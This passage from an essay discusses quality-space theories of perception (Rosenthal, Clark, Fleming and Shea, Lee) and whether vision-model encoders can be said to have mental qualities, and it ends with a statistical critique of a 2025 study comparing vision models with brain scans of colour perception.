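Comparisons between very different qualities are even more doubtful. Orange is clearly more like red than like green, but it is unclear how to decide whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Animals can't give verbal judgements of this kind, but experimenters can train them to respond differently to stimuli they can tell apart.

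Rosenthal accepts that nobody would build a whole map one JND at a time, and he regards multidimensional scaling as a useful shortcut. In theory, though, he replaces judged similarity with a count of JNDs, which has the problem of diminishing returns described earlier.

### Starting from similarity

Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines each quality by its similarities to the others. Orange is roughly midway between red and yellow, and more like either of them than like turquoise. The definition can't mention a stimulus because different people need different stimuli to experience the same quality. For example, a person asked to find a green with no hint of yellow or blue will reliably choose the same colour chip, but another person will choose a different one. Each person's chip looks purely green to them, and that green has the same relations to their other colours.

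Rosenthal criticises Clark for relying on introspection, and quotes a passage in which Clark recommends describing similarities without mentioning stimuli. But in context, that passage is about how to define a colour term. Clark works out the order of the qualities from how people match, discriminate and compare stimuli, so the two methods are closer than Rosenthal suggests. Their deeper disagreement is over holism, which Rosenthal rejects. Clark identifies each quality by its place in the entire pattern of similarities, not just by its nearest neighbours.

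Clark's and Rosenthal's accounts seem to differ when part of the colour space is missing. The visual system codes red and green as opposites, and Clark infers that someone who cannot see green cannot see red either. Rosenthal's account seems to imply that red would stay the same as long as the colours nearest to it remained.

In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea consider the hypothesis that similarity is part of experience itself, so that seeing red includes experiencing it as closer to orange than to blue. On a modest version, people experience only the relations between qualities they are actually experiencing, such as the colours of an apple and an orange on the same table. On a stronger version, the whole space of possible colours affects every colour experience. Fleming and Shea compare this to the dot on a phone's map, which represents the user's position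 relative to everything else shown. If the stronger version is right, an animal whose only possible experience was one flash of light could not see that flash as red, blue or any other specific colour.

Some theories of consciousness fit these hypotheses more easily than others. In localist theories, activity within the sensory areas is enough for consciousness. In workspace theories, the brain must also share the information widely, and in higher-order theories, it must also represent or monitor its own sensory states. Fleming and Shea divide workspace and higher-order theories into full-content versions, in which a second state must repeat the sensory content, and lean versions, in which the brain only has to share or tag that content.

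| Theory | To explain experienced relations between current qualities | To explain an effect of the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Distances between current patterns of activity | The wider sensory network, including its connections, as well as the current pattern |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | A second state that reproduces those relations | A second state that reproduces the entire space, which is difficult |
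| Lean workspace or higher-order | The sensory patterns, once shared or tagged | The wider sensory network, once its content is shared or tagged |

Researchers could test the stronger hypothesis by disabling part of the sensory network and then recreating the exact pattern of activity that normally accompanies a particular colour. If the experience depends on the whole space, it should change even though the pattern is the same. Fleming and Shea note that such interventions are currently most practical in animals, whose experiences are hard to study.

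The intervention would be easy in an encoder, because an experimenter can delete any connection and set any activation. But if the later layers received the same activations as before, they would produce the same output, so any difference in experience would not appear in the output.

### Qualities as regions

The maps described so far mostly represent each quality or state as a point. Lee, in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that a point can't represent an imprecise experience. People may see an object as crimson when they look straight at it, but only as red when it is at the edge of their vision. Lee proposes representing the experience of crimson as a small region of colour space and the less precise experience of red as a larger one.

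Imprecision is different from noise. Lee imagines two people, Aya and Beto, who each look at the same scarlet chip several times. Aya's colour vision is precise but noisy, because she experiences a specific shade each time but the shade varies at random. Beto has exactly the same experience every time, so his colour vision is reliable, but it is imprecise because he experiences only red and not any specific shade.

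Regions also help to explain a familiar puzzle, in which colour a looks the same as b, and b the same as c, but a and c look different. Lee defines the overlap of two regions as the size of their shared part divided by their average size. The chance of the puzzling pattern then depends on

overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × [1 − overlap(A, C)]

For example, suppose three hue qualities cover 0 to 10, 4 to 14 and 8 to 18 on a line. The overlap is 0.6 for each neighbouring pair and 0.2 for the outer pair, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.29. Lee presents this as a first approximation, because noise and other influences on people's judgements could change the probability.

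Lee measures similarity by averaging the distances between points in two regions, with an adjustment for the shared part so that every region is at distance 0 from itself. By this measure, the first two hue qualities are 4 apart. A broad quality covering 0 to 10 and a precise one covering 4 to 6 are 2.4 apart, although both are centred on 5. A separate score compares precision by dividing the smaller size by the larger, which gives 0.2 for this pair.

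Noise gives an encoder a cloud of possible states, but each trial produces a single point in that cloud, so the encoder resembles Aya more than Beto, even though the cloud may look like one of Lee's regions. A state that many different inputs produce is a better analogy for imprecision. In the earlier example of a unit that adds two pixels, an activation of 1 could come from any pair of brightnesses that add up to 1. This is only an analogy, because the encoder's metamers are images and Lee's regions contain possible values of a mental quality.

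Lee suggests estimating the sizes of human regions from just-noticeable differences, on the assumption that finer discrimination goes with more precise experience. This works only if noise stays constant or the experimenter can correct for it. In an encoder, doubling the added noise would make all the regions larger without making any state less precise.

### Whether an encoder discriminates

Rosenthal's 2025 paper concerns people and animals, not AI models. Applying it to an encoder is therefore analysis, and he might reject the conclusions.

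The best case for calling an encoder's states mental qualities is that Rosenthal's theory sets few requirements. It doesn't require consciousness, verbal reports or similarity judgements, and forced choices and trained responses count as evidence. Suppose a network that names colours gives different answers for crimson and scarlet. Its later layers respond to the difference between the encoder's states for the two colours, without an experimenter having to decode it. If the states were the same, the answers would be too, so the states play the role that Rosenthal gives to mental qualities.

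Clark argues that the states between a sense organ and a muscle must vary in at least as many ways as the discriminations that depend on them, just as a switch with four wires can't connect six people. The same reasoning applies to the layers of a network. It shows that the states must have a certain structure, but not that they are mental.

The first objection is that when researchers train a classifier on the states of a general-purpose encoder, the classifier rather than the encoder tells the colours apart. A doctor can use a thermometer to distinguish two temperatures, but that doesn't mean the thermometer has mental qualities. The readout may also rely on a difference that the rest of the network doesn't use, as with the colour unit whose outgoing weight was zero. A map made this way shows what a suitable readout could discriminate, which is not enough for Rosenthal's first premise.

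A network that itself uses the differences avoids this objection but faces another. If the first premise applies to anything that responds differently to different stimuli, then a coin-sorting machine has mental qualities for the sizes of coins, which few people would accept. If the premise applies only to perceivers, someone must first show that the network perceives, and a map of thresholds can't show that. Rosenthal compares people making perceptual decisions to measuring devices, but he doesn't claim that measuring devices have mental qualities.

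His defence of unconscious mental qualities doesn't show that an encoder has them. He argues that conscious discrimination relies on mental qualities, so there is no good reason to deny that unconscious discrimination does too. With people, this argument can start from conscious cases that nobody disputes, but there are no such cases in an encoder.

A defender could accept that coin sorters have a few very simple mental qualities. That position is consistent, but it makes "mental quality" mean little more than an internal difference that affects a response. Researchers can already establish such differences in encoders without using the term.

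Rosenthal also suggests a test for consciousness in animals. If an animal misses a change in a scene, but a separate test shows that its visual system registered the change, the best explanation may be that it perceived the change only unconsciously. This would imply that it perceives other things consciously. Vision-language models can produce a similar pattern, as when readouts detected blurring that rarely changed the models' answers. This does not justify inferring that the models are conscious, because training may not have taught the later layers to use that information, and this explanation requires no distinction between conscious and unconscious perception.

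### The inverted spectrum

In the thought experiment philosophers call the inverted spectrum, Otto sees tomatoes the way Sally sees grass, and grass the way she sees tomatoes. Both learnt to call tomatoes red, and they agree about which colours look alike. The inversion could go undetected only if swapping the qualities preserved every relation among them.

For example, suppose red, yellow, green and blue are the corners of a square, in that order. Yellow is as far from red as from green, and so is blue, so swapping red and green leaves all the distances unchanged. The map then fits two assignments of qualities to stimuli equally well. If yellow were closer to red than to green, the swap would put it closer to green, and Otto and Sally would disagree about which colour yellow resembled more.

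Clark argues that human colour space is too asymmetrical for an inversion to go undetected. The most saturated yellow looks more like white than the most saturated red does, which rules out exchanging red and yellow. Reds and greens also become visible before yellows and blues at dawn, so the red-green pair can't be exchanged with the yellow-blue pair. Neither fact rules out exchanging red and green. Ruling that out requires some difference between those two, such as people's uneven ability to tell wavelengths apart across the spectrum, which Clark also describes.

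Rosenthal goes further and argues that a symmetrical quality space would fold over on itself, because qualities on opposite sides would have identical relations and therefore be the same quality. This seems wrong. The red and green corners of the square have matching relations to the other corners, so those relations don't determine which corner is red and which is green. But the two corners are also some distance from each other, and a person could easily tell them apart, so they are still two qualities.

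If an encoder's colour map were lopsided in the same way as the human one, researchers could work out which of its states corresponded to human red. (As described earlier, alignment can fail on a symmetrical map even when the match is perfect.) But the correspondence would not show that the encoder experiences red, or anything else. A spreadsheet of distances from a good colour-difference formula also has much of the structure of human colour vision, and we have no reason to think it sees colours.

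Neuroscientists use shared structure to study experience. Fleming and Shea describe evidence that colours can be decoded from two visual areas, V1 and V4, but that only V4 reflects the similarity structure of colour experience. This suggests that V4, rather than V1, is part of the basis of conscious colour experience. Here, neuroscientists already know that people experience colours and are looking for the part of the brain responsible. The same inference can't establish whether an unfamiliar system has any experiences.

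Structuralism, the view that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the type of experience it is, doesn't solve this problem either. Fleming and Shea define it as a view about what distinguishes one conscious experience from another, so it already assumes that the experiences are conscious.

### Brain activity without a report

Human similarity judgements reflect both perception and the work of answering a question, which the no-report experiments mentioned earlier try to separate. Fleming and Shea describe evidence that activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can exaggerate or compress differences between stimuli depending on whether they matter for the task, while sensory areas are less affected.

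*Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (Xu, 2025) compared vision models with brain scans of 20 people from a public dataset by Hirao and colleagues. In the no-report condition, participants passively looked at nine colours. In the report condition, they judged how similar successive colours were.

"No-report" means only that the participants had no task that required a response. They could still see the colours and could have described them if asked. They may also have named the colours silently or let their minds wander. By contrast, nobody knows whether an encoder has anything to report.

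Xu used a form of RSA. For each person, Xu calculated the correlation between the patterns of brain activity for the two colours in each of 36 pairs. Xu then did the same for 31 vision models, using the layer of each that best predicted activity in area V4 of the primate brain. A model's score was the rank correlation between its 36 values and a person's, averaged over the 20 people.

The models scored 0.020 on average without reports and −0.010 with them, and 28 of the 31 scored higher without reports. Xu concludes that the models align better with pure perception and fail to capture the effects of doing a task.

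Both averages are so close to zero that this conclusion is premature. If a model's 36 values were unrelated to a person's, their correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.17 by chance. Averaging over 20 people would reduce this to about 0.04, which is larger than either average or the difference between them. This assumes that the values are independent, which is only roughly true. Xu describes a method for estimating the highest score that the variation between people would allow, but reports neither this estimate nor a significance test.

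The count of 28 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models were compared with the same 20 brains and many of them probably represent colours in similar ways. A chance pattern in the brain data could therefore have raised most of their scores together.

Xu also reports that training on images with captions raised the score of a vision transformer by 0.058 and lowered that of a convolutional network by 0.047, compared with versions trained on labels. With one comparison for each architecture and effects this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

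Many of the models' similarity tables had a symmetrical pattern that the average human table lacked. Xu attributes the pattern to the HSV colour system, which represents hue as an angle on a circle. Xu takes its absence in people as a sign that brains represent colour differently, but noise in the scans could also have hidden it. Xu suggests testing a model based only on hue angle, which would show whether the networks' scores depend on anything more complicated than the order of hues around the circle.

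The scores may also be low because the analysis used the most responsive points across the whole brain, not just those in visual areas. If V4 reflects the structure of colour experience and many other areas don't, combining them could hide a real match. Xu plans to analyse V1, V4 and a later visual area separately.
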